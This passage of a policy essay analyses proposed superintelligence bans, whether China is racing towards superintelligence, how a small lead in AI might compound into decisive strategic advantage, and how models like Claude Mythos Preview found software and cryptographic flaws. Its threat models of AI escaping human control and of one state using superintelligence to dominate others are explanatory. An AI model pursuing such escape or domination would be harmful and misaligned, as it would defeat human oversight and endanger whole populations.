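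Supporters of a halt mainly reply that many experts put the chance of extinction from AI at around 10%. With a world population of eight billion, that amounts to 800 million expected deaths. About 60 million people die each year from all causes. Even if superintelligence could prevent all those deaths, a halt that removed the whole extinction risk could last about 13 years before the delay led to more deaths than the halt was expected to prevent. At a 1% risk, that period would be only 16 months. Justifying a halt of several decades therefore requires a higher estimate of the risk, a more modest view of the benefits, or concern for the generations that extinction would prevent.

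### Would the limits catch today's AI?

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' account, AI already in use has traits the bill would ban. The bill's wording makes this a serious problem. In their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar define superintelligence to include AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This is closer to AGI than to superintelligence, and a prosecutor could argue that some current models qualify. A vague definition might be acceptable for a short pause, but it is a poor basis for a permanent ban with prison sentences.

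The MIRI draft is much clearer about its limit on training. Scher and colleagues deliberately set it below the frontier, at 10²⁴ operations, because nobody knows how much computation would be dangerous and they want a safety margin. By mid-2025, developers had already trained between 50 and 100 models with more computation than that. Under the draft, owners could still run these models but not train them much further. Scher and colleagues point out that the naval treaty of 1922 also set limits below what countries already had and required them to scrap dozens of warships.

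### What if one country refuses?

A ban in one country would not achieve much. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China also stopped but no one else did, the next competitor might need a couple of years. They think the two powers could bring in or hold back almost everyone else, because few companies can make advanced chips and a serious project needs thousands of them. Their argument is convincing for now, but it would weaken if new methods made training much cheaper.

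This objection applies more strongly to the Sanders-Casar bill than to the treaty. Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, is open to a temporary pause and has long wanted an AI agency, but he opposes a ban that is both permanent and unilateral. In the second table above, the bill would commit the United States to halting before it knew what China would do. Congress could reduce that risk by having the permanent ban take effect only once China adopted an equivalent ban that American inspectors could check. The temporary pause is easier to defend without China's participation, provided it is shorter than the American lead.

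### Would it take force?

Katzke and Futerman hope that enforcement would hardly be necessary, because a government that understood the danger would not want to cheat. Their argument depends on every government sharing their view of the risk. A leader who thought the chance of losing control was 2% would still be in a prisoner's dilemma, and would see other countries' restraint as a chance to get ahead.

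Scher and colleagues' draft agreement starts enforcement with sanctions and visa bans but allows any member, as a last resort, to sabotage a forbidden project, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. The attacker would have to explain its aims publicly, stop once the threat was gone, and take no territory. Other members would promise not to retaliate. A country could leave with a year's notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters first, and members could still attack it later if it tried to build superintelligence.

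These rules might work against a small country, but they would be much harder to apply to the United States and China, the two countries that matter most. Under the draft, surprise inspections of suspected sites need the agreement of the whole council, so either country could veto an inspection on its own territory. Each would have to rely on its own spies to catch the other cheating at a hidden site and, if they succeeded, decide whether to attack a nuclear power.

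## What China is pursuing, and the view that there is no race to superintelligence

Supporters of the fifth view believe that China is not racing, at least not towards superintelligence. If they are right, the United States has no race to win, slow down or end by negotiation. Their evidence is good but uneven, because "China" here means a leadership, several ministries and about a dozen companies, and the companies seem to want something different from the state.

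### What Chinese leaders and ministries have said

China's main AI policy is the "AI+" initiative, which the State Council issued in August 2025. The council wants AI agents and smart devices to reach an adoption rate above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. *Inside China's mind on AI* (VandeHei, 2026) describes this as integrating AI across 90% of the economy, which makes it sound more demanding than it is. The council did not explain how officials should measure adoption, so a factory where only one employee uses a chatbot might count.

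Transformer points out that AI+ does not mention AGI or superintelligence. Its most urgent purposes are economic growth and coping with an ageing population. China's over-60 population is nearly as large as the entire US population, so China has an obvious use for robots. The Five-Year Plan of March 2026 has a chapter on computing power, but its only commitment on AGI is to "explore development paths", which is weak compared with the numerical targets for adoption.

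China's leader, Xi Jinping, calls for both speed and control in AI development. In Shanghai in July 2026, he compared AI to a fine horse that should run fast and steadily. Xinhua's commentary *The Swift Horse and the Dialectics of AI Development and Governance* (2026) added that without reins the horse might become too wild to ride. In Washington in September, Xi said that AI "must be kept under human control" (Lee, *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?*, 2026), and he repeated the point to Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November (Xiong, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations*, 2026).

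"Human control" could mean preventing a rogue superintelligence or making sure that chatbots do not criticise the Communist Party. Puel (2026), in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA*, argues that China's pursuit of AI is inseparable from the need to preserve the Party's control. That reading fits a warning in September from the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, that AI could help enemies wage "cognitive warfare against China" and threaten its political system. VandeHei concludes that the regime worries mostly about AI turning against it.

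The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers have been preparing for some of the same risks that alarm Anthropic's researchers. But preparing for these risks does not necessarily mean slowing AI development. In *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, Rapley (2026) describes Beijing as inviting Americans to slow down their own dangerous AI systems, and he expects China to continue at its usual pace.

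### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), an essay signed Qing Yuan. The essay warns that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and might even threaten human survival.

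jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, collected reactions. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, called it the strongest language on existential risk in so authoritative an outlet. Others may take it as the journal's own view and not a change of policy. Even the key phrase is open to dispute, since some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst", which need not involve AI that improves itself.

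The essay as a whole is also less dramatic than the quoted warning suggests. The warning takes up one sentence, after mentions of deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan gives far more space to poor countries' exclusion from AI and to "individual countries" that impose export controls. Qing Yuan recommends that governments start cooperating on weather warnings, disease monitoring and disaster relief, where they have least to lose, and leave industry reasonable room to experiment, but does not ask anyone to slow down.

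Qiushi's website repeated the warning eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026). Extinction risk has probably become a safe subject for Chinese officials to raise, which is a real change even if Beijing has not decided to do anything about it. The warnings also make it harder to argue that nobody near power in China has thought about superintelligence, since some of them describe it as a danger.

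### What the laboratories want

Chinese companies sound much more like American ones. In May 2026 Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, spoke to investors behind closed doors for almost four hours, and a transcript leaked in July. *What Did Liang Wenfeng Discuss in His Closed-Door Meeting?* (Li and Wen, 2026) reports that an institutional investor in the company confirmed it. Liang told the investors that DeepSeek works only on the main line towards AGI and treats its products as by-products.

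He also described the route. Elsewhere's *What Did Liang Wenfeng Say at the Four-Hour Investor Meeting?* (2026) gives these steps:

1. Models learn to reason in writing before they answer, which Liang considers last year's step.
2. They work as agents, which is this year's.
3. They keep learning from experience, as an employee does, instead of needing the full background to every task.
4. They reach a "gradual singularity", at which they can do everything people can, including developing better AI.
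5. They gain bodies and work in the physical world.

The fourth step is recursive self-improvement, though it goes by a different name. Liang said that DeepSeek builds its models first to be useful to DeepSeek itself, because he thinks this is the fastest way to AGI. He was raising money, which gave him a reason to sound ambitious, but he also told his investors that a full turn to making money was very far off, and he had little reason to make that up.

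According to jacquesthibs, Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". jacquesthibs's impression is that Chinese companies have come to believe in AGI but not yet in superintelligence. In Thompson's *How China Thinks About AI* (2026), a set of expert interviews, Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute says he is an outlier in thinking that Chinese firms take AGI and self-improvement more seriously than most people believe. He says these firms see themselves as fast followers who can leave the hard work on safety and security to the Americans and borrow the results.

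Zilan Qian of the Oxford China Policy Lab finds that Chinese scientists tend to expect human-level AI to emerge slowly from robots that learn by acting in the world, rather than from software that rewrites itself in a data centre. She suspects that each country expects the kind of AI it is best equipped to build, since China has robot factories and few advanced chips while the United States has the reverse.

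### Who is paying

The Chinese state has paid for some of this work, but not all of it. DeepSeek's first outside funding round, in June 2026, raised more than 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion). *Liang Wenfeng's Closed-Door Meeting Leaks* (Lin, 2026) reports that Liang himself supplied about 20 billion yuan, and that a national AI fund invested alongside companies such as Tencent and the battery maker CATL.

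Bank of America estimated in mid-2025 that China's total capital spending on AI would reach $84 billion to $98 billion that year, with the government providing more than half. Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet and Meta together spent roughly $400 billion on capital projects in 2025, much of it on AI data centres. These figures are not strictly comparable, because the American ones include warehouses and the Chinese ones may leave out cheap land and electricity from local governments. People with the same facts disagree because some compare the two governments and see the Chinese state spending heavily on AI, while others compare the two countries and see American industry outspending China about four to one.

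Liang Wenfeng said DeepSeek had computing power equal to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and was trying to catch up with American rivals using a twentieth of their compute. ifeng Tech's *Liang Wenfeng's Fundraising Meeting in Quotations* (2026) records his estimate that DeepSeek was 12 to 18 months behind them, a wider gap than most outsiders estimate.

### Why spreading a technology may matter more than inventing it

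Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives the best argument for Beijing's emphasis on adoption. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) he studies general-purpose technologies, such as steam power and electricity, which almost every industry can use. Firms gain little from these technologies until they have reorganised their work and trained their staff, which takes decades. Ding concludes that the country with the largest pool of competent ordinary engineers benefits most, and that it may not be the country with the best inventors.

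One of Ding's cases is the rivalry between Germany and the United States before the First World War. Germany dominated chemicals, the most advanced science-based industry of the time, and by 1914 made nearly 90% of the world's synthetic dyes. Yet the United States became the leading economy, although its scientists were mostly behind Europe's, which suggests that leadership in the newest industry does not decide national power. He attributes much of the American success to machine tools. American firms took techniques for making interchangeable gun parts and applied them to sewing machines, bicycles and cars. Colleges founded with federal land grants trained mechanical engineers in large numbers. From the 1860s, manufacturers began adopting a standard screw thread that an ordinary workshop could cut cheaply, so that one firm's bolts fitted another firm's machines.

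If AI follows the same pattern, a six-month lead in models matters little when reorganising hospitals and factories might take ten years. China has some advantages in that slower contest. It installed more than half of the world's new industrial robots in 2024, and VandeHei cites a forecast that it will add almost six times as much generating capacity as the United States over five years. But Ding does not think his theory favours China. In earlier work he found that China spreads new technology through its economy less well than you would expect from its research output. AI+ may therefore be an attempt to fix a weakness, and Americans who see it as a clever alternative to their own plan could be giving Beijing too much credit.

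Ding's argument is weaker for AI than for machine tools in one respect. An AI that could redesign itself and train its own operators, which machine tools could not do, would shorten the decades that his theory depends on. Some uses of AI also need hardly any adoption, since a model that finds flaws in a power company's software is dangerous even if only one person uses it.

### Who gains from talk of a race

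American companies have invoked China when it served their interests. Sam Altman warned American spy agencies in 2017 about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said OpenAI would need billions of federal dollars to compete with it. One official later concluded that the claim was just a sales pitch. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that the United States would fall behind Chinese competitors if it restricted innovation in areas such as facial recognition. When California considered a bill requiring safety tests in 2024, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a website warning that it would "let China take the lead on AI". OpenAI's submission for the 2025 Action Plan mentions China more than 30 times and connects it to every proposal, including looser copyright rules.

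Transformer, which assembled these cases, argues that race talk also does damage in China. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, was at a conference in Shanghai when the Action Plan came out. A Chinese participant complained that its opening line about global dominance made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails.

The record is embarrassing, but it is mostly a reason to distrust the companies, which would exaggerate a real race as readily as an imaginary one. Altman's 2017 claim looks false because no such project has come to light in the nine years since. We need the same kind of evidence to settle whether there is a race today.

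### The case that China is racing anyway

Supporters of the fifth view rely heavily on published plans, but the Chinese military does not publish its own, so its purchases reveal more about its aims. McFaul, Bresnick and Chou of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology examined 2,857 AI-related contract awards from 2023 and 2024 and found many private companies and universities among the suppliers. The awards show that the military is eager to acquire AI and can draw on civilian laboratories to get it. They don't show that it is seeking superintelligence, since an army can buy software for drones or for sorting intelligence reports without expecting AI to become smarter than people.

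China can also keep a large project quiet. Reuters reported in December 2025 that engineers in a guarded Shenzhen laboratory, some working under false names, had built a prototype of the advanced lithography machine that only ASML sells. Few outsiders had thought China was so close. AI+ does not mention superintelligence, but that does not prove that no official is working on it.

The best argument, though, is that China's restraint may come from scarcity. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* attributes the focus on efficiency and adoption partly to industry constraints. Liang confirmed this for his own company when he told investors that DeepSeek believes in scale and trains models of their present size only because it lacks the resources for larger ones. A lab like that would train larger models as soon as it had more chips.

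Governments can also change their minds quickly. In early 1940 the US government's entire budget for atomic bomb research was $6,000, and three years later it was building secret cities to develop the bomb. Chinese leaders could change their minds in a similar way if an American model did something frightening enough, and the Qiushi essay suggests that some of them are watching for that.

Both sides tend to claim more than the evidence supports. As far as outsiders can tell, the Chinese government is not running a crash programme for superintelligence, but several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI and would welcome AI that improves itself. This eases worries about war, but it offers much less support for slowing American development, since a fast follower will close the gap whether or not its government thinks it is racing.

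### Two earlier races

Rivals have misjudged each other's weapons programmes before, and two American cases are well documented.

German chemists discovered nuclear fission in Berlin in December 1938. In August 1939, Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Franklin Roosevelt that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czech mines it had seized. Many of the physicists who joined the Manhattan Project were refugees who knew how good their former colleagues were, and they believed Germany was ahead in building an atomic bomb.

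The United States was ahead of Germany in developing an atomic bomb for most of the Second World War. Early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would come too late to affect the fighting and handed the research back to civilian institutes. That year the US Army took over the American project, which grew enormously. German physicists never achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. An Allied intelligence mission learned most of this in November 1944 from papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left in Strasbourg.

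The fear of a German bomb was reasonable in 1939, when nobody could have known whether the German army would decide to build one. After November 1944 the original reason for the American bomb was gone, but work continued at full speed, and only one scientist, Joseph Rotblat, is known to have quit for reasons of conscience. If the United States learned that China had no interest in superintelligence, American AI laboratories would probably not stop either.

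In October 1957 the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on a rocket that could also carry a nuclear warhead to America. Within a year, US intelligence projected that the Soviets could have 500 intercontinental missiles by the early 1960s. Nikita Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that his factories turned out missiles like sausages. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles, produced the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 election.

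The missile gap was in America's favour. American spy satellites began returning film in August 1960, and by September 1961 the official estimate had fallen to between 10 and 25 Soviet launchers. The Soviet Union actually had about four long-range missiles ready to fire. Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had told reporters in February 1961 that there was no gap, but the White House disowned the remark. McNamara's deputy told the public the truth in a speech that October. By then the new administration had sped up its missile programmes, and the United States went on to deploy 1,000 Minuteman missiles.

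This case resembles the present one more closely. American analysts knew what Soviet industry could build and assumed it was doing so. People seeking budgets or votes repeated the highest estimates, and the Soviet Union gained from looking stronger than it was. A Chinese founder who promises investors AGI has reasons similar to Khrushchev's for not correcting an American who overrates him.

Besides these two overestimates, analysts have also underestimated a rival. In July 1949 the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most probably have an atomic bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one the next month. The safer lesson is that analysts go wrong when they reason from what a rival could do or what it says in public, and do better once they have something they can count.

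### What a Chinese drive for superintelligence would look like

Counting chips is the best way to tell whether China is pursuing superintelligence or wide adoption of AI. Both require the same scarce hardware, but AI+ spreads it among millions of users, while a bid for superintelligence would concentrate it on research. If one Chinese project were running several hundred thousand advanced chips while hospitals and factories went short, AI+ could not explain it. *China Is Running a Different AI Race* (Osaji, 2026) describes how the state has tightened its control over where companies build data centres. But that is far less than pooling the chips inside them, and Transformer found no concerted move to do so.

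Funding would be another sign of a state AGI programme. A national fund that buys a minority stake in DeepSeek is acting like an investor, but a central body would be running a programme if it paid for training runs directly, set a date for AGI and could order Alibaba and Tencent to lend their researchers. The wording of official plans would probably also change from "exploring" AGI to achieving it, although the government might leave the public wording unchanged if the programme were secret.

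Liang has promised that the models DeepSeek releases are identical to the ones it uses for its own service. If DeepSeek and its competitors began keeping their best models for internal research, they might be preparing to automate that research. But they might also have decided to charge more or become worried about misuse, so this would be weak evidence without the other signs.

The researchers on a secret AI project would be harder to hide than its software. In 1942 a young Soviet physicist, Georgy Flyorov, noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing papers on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. Chinese AI researchers still publish a great deal, including on self-improvement. If the best-known researchers from several rival companies stopped publishing in the same few months, American analysts would have good reason to conclude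 that they were working on a secret project.

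## Whether the first state to reach superintelligence would dominate the others

If the first state to build superintelligence could dominate all the others, a secret project to build it would be worth enormous risks, and rivals would have good reason to sabotage it. If not, finishing second would be a setback like many that great powers have survived.

### What domination requires

Bostrom defined a decisive strategic advantage as technological and other advantages large enough to allow "complete world domination". This requires far more than being the strongest country, as the United States has been since 1945. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that whether an advantage is decisive depends on the opposition, so a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Likewise, a superintelligence that could overwhelm the armies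 of 2026 might not overwhelm armies that already use AI nearly as capable as it is.

To dominate, a state would need AI far more capable than its rivals', a way to turn that into military or economic power, and enough time to do so before they caught up or hit back. The American atomic monopoly met the equivalent of only the first condition. The United States tested its first atomic bomb in July 1945, 49 months before the Soviet Union did. But in 1947 it had only about 13 bombs, and would have had to send them past Soviet defences in slow bombers. The Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin in 1948, while the United States was still the only country with atomic bombs. The American stockpile did not reach several hundred until after the Soviet Union had its own bombs.

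A state may also choose not to use its advantage. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted the United States to threaten war, if necessary, to make the Soviet Union accept international control of atomic weapons, but President Harry Truman never made that threat. Domination also has to last, and Pimpale, in *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, asks whether a military coup that held power for only a few days should count.

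Bostrom thought the outcome would depend largely on how quickly AI went from roughly human ability to superintelligence. If that took days or weeks, a project a few months ahead would finish the transition before its rivals began it. If it took decades, several projects would go through it at the same time. Most current projections fall between these extremes, where he thought either outcome was possible.

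Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argues that the leader could dominate even without a sudden leap. His opponents expect rivals to buy or steal the leader's technology, or to form an alliance against the leader. He relies on historical analogies, which he concedes are only one kind of argument. But a lead of a few months does become more valuable when progress speeds up, and the increase can be calculated with simple arithmetic.

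### How six months becomes a large gap

*Effective compute* is processing power multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. A laboratory that doubles its chips and halves the computation each task needs has four times as much effective compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, a country with a six-month lead has about three times as much as its rival, because half a year of growth multiplies it by the square root of ten, or about 3.2.

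If AI makes research ten times as fast in the leading country, and the rival reaches the same point six months later, the leader makes five years of progress in those six months. Its lead is still six months, but its advantage grows to a factor of 10⁵, or 100,000. That is roughly the difference between GPT-2, which in 2019 often lost track of a story within a page, and GPT-4, which in 2023 did well on a simulated bar exam.

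This calculation assumes that AI speeds up chip production as much as it speeds up research. Algorithms can improve as fast as researchers think of ideas and test them, while a chip factory takes years to build. If better algorithms and additional chips each account for half of the growth (a factor of 3.2 a year from each), and AI speeds up only the algorithms, the gap is much smaller:

| Speed of research with AI's help | Gap after six months if algorithms and chips both speed up | Gap after six months if only algorithms speed up |
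|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3 | 3 |
| Twice as fast | 10 | 6 |
| Three times as fast | 32 | 10 |
| Ten times as fast | 100,000 | 560 |

Judging by METR's finding about Anthropic, the second row is closest to the present, though the finding covers only one company and METR did not credit AI agents with all of the change. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, has also found signs of acceleration. It measures the length of the hacking tasks that AI can complete on its own. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the estimated doubling time for that length fell from eight months to 4.7, and that two models released in the spring of 2026 beat even the faster trend. These results measure what models can do, and AI's help with research is only one possible reason for the improvement.

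Experiments may keep the speed-up in research well below tenfold. If researchers spend a quarter of their time waiting for experiments to run, AI that did everything else instantly would make research only four times as fast. For a tenfold speed-up, waiting could take up no more than a tenth of their time. AI might reduce the waiting by designing smaller experiments and making fewer mistakes, but nobody knows by how much.

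Ideas may also become harder to find. If each doubling of efficiency takes more than twice as much research as the last, progress will slow even while the number of AI researchers grows. Having 560 times the effective compute also does not make a system 560 times as capable, and military commanders would still have to work out how to use it.

### From better AI to more power

*Superintelligence Strategy* suggests that a state with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the Conquistadors were to the Aztecs. Mazarr objects that the paper does not explain precisely how this would happen. The Spanish conquest is also a poor example of what technology alone can do. Hernán Cortés took the Aztec capital in 1521 with fewer than a thousand Spaniards, but he also had tens of thousands of local allies, and smallpox had killed many of the defenders.

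Aschenbrenner makes a better argument in *Situational Awareness*. He accepts that the United States could fall behind in stealth aircraft or hypersonic missiles and still keep the military balance. But he thinks superintelligence is different because it would improve every weapon at once, so a rival could not make up for being behind in one technology by being ahead in another.

*Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems* (2025), by Jim Mitre and Joel Predd of RAND, distinguishes between a sudden "wonder weapon" and a slower shift in the balance of power. A six-month lead might be enough to develop a wonder weapon but would hardly begin to shift the balance of power. The paper's other three problems are amateurs who learn to make weapons of mass destruction, AI that acts on its own, and instability while AGI is being developed. A country could suffer from all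 three even if it had AGI first.

CNAS also rejects the idea that AGI automatically brings dominance. Its August 2026 report describes five mechanisms by which Washington or Beijing might gain or lose power and divides the arrival of AGI into four phases. This framework is more useful than asking who reaches AGI first, because a country could gain from its lead early and lose ground later, for example if its rival used AI better.

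### Disarming a nuclear power

A state that could destroy or disable its rivals' nuclear weapons would come closest to a decisive strategic advantage. *Outcomes of the Geopolitical Singularity* predicts that the gap in technology could become so large that one country could do this with minimal retaliation. AI might find submarines in sensor data, track mobile missile launchers or break into command networks.

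An attacker would need almost perfect results to disarm a nuclear-armed rival. Suppose the rival has 200 nuclear launchers and an attack has a 99% chance of destroying each of them. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or 87%. If the attack were 99.9% reliable against each launcher, that chance would still be 18%, and a single missile can destroy a city. Missile defences would improve the attacker's odds, but the attacker could not test the whole plan in advance.

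These figures apply only if each launcher must be disabled separately. The most worrying possibility is an attack on the command network, which might disable them all at once. Nuclear states have prepared for something like this since the Cold War. British submarines, for example, carry handwritten instructions from the prime minister in case the government is destroyed. Fearon therefore seems right, for now, to doubt that AGI could disarm a well-prepared nuclear power, although he could not rule out methods nobody has thought of.

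Rivals would also respond. China has at least 600 nuclear warheads and is building more. It could keep more submarines at sea or prepare to launch as soon as it detected an attack, and both are easier than building superintelligence. Being ready to launch that quickly would make American dominance less likely, but it would also increase the risk of an accidental war. The Perry World House collection considers whether the uncertain period before AGI might be the most dangerous.

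Nuclear weapons do not protect everything a state cares about. They can deter an invasion, but no one would believe a threat to start a nuclear war over lost export markets. A country with superintelligence might therefore gain a great deal of influence over China or Russia without being able to conquer them.

### Autonomous weapons and the factories behind them

A country could improve its existing drones overnight by sending them better software. If its AI could coordinate thousands of them while the enemy's could manage only dozens, a smaller force might beat a larger one. This advantage would matter most in a short war between forces already in place.

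The outcome of a long war would depend on production. Ukraine made more than two million drones in 2024, many with Chinese parts, and still could not drive Russia out. A superintelligence could quickly design better drones, but China is much better placed than the United States to make their motors and batteries.

AI might eventually run factories that build more factories. Suppose a country starts with 10,000 capable robots and doubles that number every six months, which is very fast for heavy industry. Reaching ten million would still take about five years. A state that was six months ahead in AI would lose its lead long before then, unless its rival found it much harder to build robots. At present, the United States has fewer robots and less manufacturing capacity than China.

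### Growing faster than everyone else

OpenAI, in a paper on international security, argues that general-purpose technologies and long-run economic strength have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have. OpenAI has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells such a technology, but many historians would agree with it. The leading state could then become dominant without a disarming strike, if its economy grew so large that other states could not resist it.

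A head start in superintelligence is not enough for a state to dominate the others. Suppose the United States produces a quarter of the world's output, and AI raises its growth rate to 30% a year while everyone else grows at 3%. If other countries match that growth after one year, the American share rises only to about 30% and stays there. If matching it takes them ten years, the American share reaches about 77%.

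*Decisive Economic Advantage* examines whether an initial lead could compound in this way. Two countries can have equally good models without having equally strong economies, because the one with more chips can run more copies, earn more from them and spend the money on still more chips. DeepSeek's R1 therefore does not rule out a compounding lead. Many people thought it did, because a Chinese laboratory under export controls had almost caught up by using its chips more efficiently.

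Several things could interrupt the cycle. Power stations take years to build, and China refines most of the world's rare earths, which go into motors and many weapons. Other countries could charge the leader more for whatever it still needed from them. Ding's research suggests that putting AI to work across an economy may take longer than gaining a lead in the technology. If American growth did keep compounding, the resulting economic lead would be harder to reverse than a military one, because a rival would have to rebuild its industry as well as copy a model.

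### Claude Mythos Preview

Hacking is the quickest way to turn better AI into power because an attacker doesn't need a factory, but it has rarely decided a war. An hour before invading Ukraine in February 2022, Russia disabled satellite modems that the Ukrainian military relied on, but Ukraine kept fighting. An attacker with superintelligence might do far more damage, and the AI model Claude Mythos Preview gave an early indication of what that could look like.

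On 7 April 2026, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues at Anthropic announced in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Anthropic had not trained it specifically for this. In an earlier test, Claude Opus 4.6 made several hundred attempts to write working attacks for flaws it had found in Firefox, and succeeded twice. When they repeated the test with Mythos Preview, it succeeded 181 times.

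Mythos Preview also found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Finding it took a thousand runs, which together cost less than $20,000 and also uncovered several dozen other problems. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an attack in the evening and had a working one by the next morning.

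Anthropic therefore knew of thousands of serious flaws that almost nobody else knew about, and more than 99% of them had not yet been fixed by the software's owners. An intelligence agency with that list could have spied on or sabotaged computers all over the world. But many of the same programs run in the United States. *Vulnerabilities uncovered in secret US government systems and software* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that testing with Mythos revealed weaknesses in classified American systems as well. Keeping the flaws secret for attacks on China would have left Americans exposed to anyone else who found them.

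Anthropic chose to help defenders by giving about 50 organisations early access so that they could check their own software. By June they had found more than 10,000 flaws (Davison 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*). Anthropic's lead over its American rival had already ended by then, after about three weeks. On 30 April, Willison (2026) noted that AISI had judged OpenAI's GPT-5.5 comparable to Mythos at finding security flaws, and that GPT-5.5 was already on general release.

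The American advantage over China lasted longer. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compares a model that the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in October with one that Anthropic released in June. The two models performed about equally well in three simulated networks, although neither completed AISI's hardest test. Moonshot published its model's weights in November, so anyone can now download it.

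Simulated networks are easier to attack than well-defended real ones. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* points out that the spring tests had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. In a simulated attack on an industrial control system, both GPT-5.5 and Mythos got stuck before they reached the controls. A government would have needed more than Mythos to turn off a rival's power grid.

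Defenders did less with their head start than Anthropic had hoped. By November, Anthropic had reported 37,966 findings, but its public record listed only 217 as fixed, according to *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) by VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws. The record may miss some repairs. Some findings were also less serious than they looked. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data-transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

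The slow repairs make the case more worrying than the three-week lead suggests. Rivals caught up quickly with the model, but many of the flaws it found were probably still unrepaired months later. A state that had secretly used them could have gained access to foreign networks and kept it after losing its lead in AI. Attackers seem to have made little use of the flaws so far, since VulnCheck knew of only two that anyone had exploited.

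China's state security minister, Chen Yixin, called Mythos a sign of a "disruptive upgrade" in hacking but did not accuse anyone of using it against China (Martin 2026, *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning*). This is only weak evidence that nobody did, because successful spying would go undetected.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

Unlike most software flaws, which affect one program, a weakness in cryptography can affect every program that relies on the same mathematics. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). They had been testing unreleased models, and told the US government first.

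The companies have not said which algorithms are weak. At worst, someone who knew how to exploit a weakness could read private messages, impersonate a bank or forge the digital signature that shows a software update is genuine. The companies say there is no immediate threat to the public. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) called the discoveries a "significant threat" to systems that protect sensitive information, but on the same day the NSA and two other federal bodies said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. Both statements could be true if an attack was very expensive or worked only against certain systems.

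Outsiders cannot tell how long the United States alone has known about these weaknesses, because the companies that discovered them "in recent months" are keeping the exact dates and their methods secret. Washington may have had several months to use the weaknesses for spying before it warned the public on 2 December, but there is no public evidence that it did.

The NSA's warning gave away much of the advantage, because codebreaking works best when the target has no reason to change its codes. After the German navy added a fourth rotor to the Enigma machines on its Atlantic submarines in February 1942, British codebreakers could not read most of that traffic for about ten months. Chinese officials can read the warning too, and any country can already adopt the US government's public standards for post-quantum cryptography as a replacement. These standards use different mathematics, and the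 companies say their findings do not affect them.

China may also find the weaknesses itself. Two American laboratories found them independently within months of each other, and it is now public knowledge that they exist. The companies point out that other countries also have research laboratories.

Keeping these weaknesses secret would have left American banks, hospitals and agencies at risk too, because they use much of the same cryptography as their foreign counterparts. Washington had the same problem with the flaws that Mythos found. This shared risk made restraint easier. The United States would have much less reason to warn anybody if superintelligence produced a weapon that threatened only other countries.

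Some of the advantage will remain despite the warning. Anthropic and OpenAI expect to replace their own vulnerable cryptography in the first half of 2027, but large governments and old industrial systems will probably take longer. Replacing it also won't protect messages that have already been recorded, so the United States could still read any Chinese messages its spy agencies have collected, if the weaknesses make that possible.

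## How large the American lead is, and whether chip controls can preserve it

During 2026, people who follow AI closely estimated the American lead over China at between a couple of weeks and a year and a half. Anthropic's target of a 12 to 24 month lead is well above most measurements. The US government's main tool for reaching that target is chip controls.

### The lead in months

The usual way to measure the American lead is to count the months between the release of a new Chinese model and that of the American model it matches. The research group Epoch AI does this with an index that combines many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) runs its own tests, which it explains in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro (CAISI, 2026).

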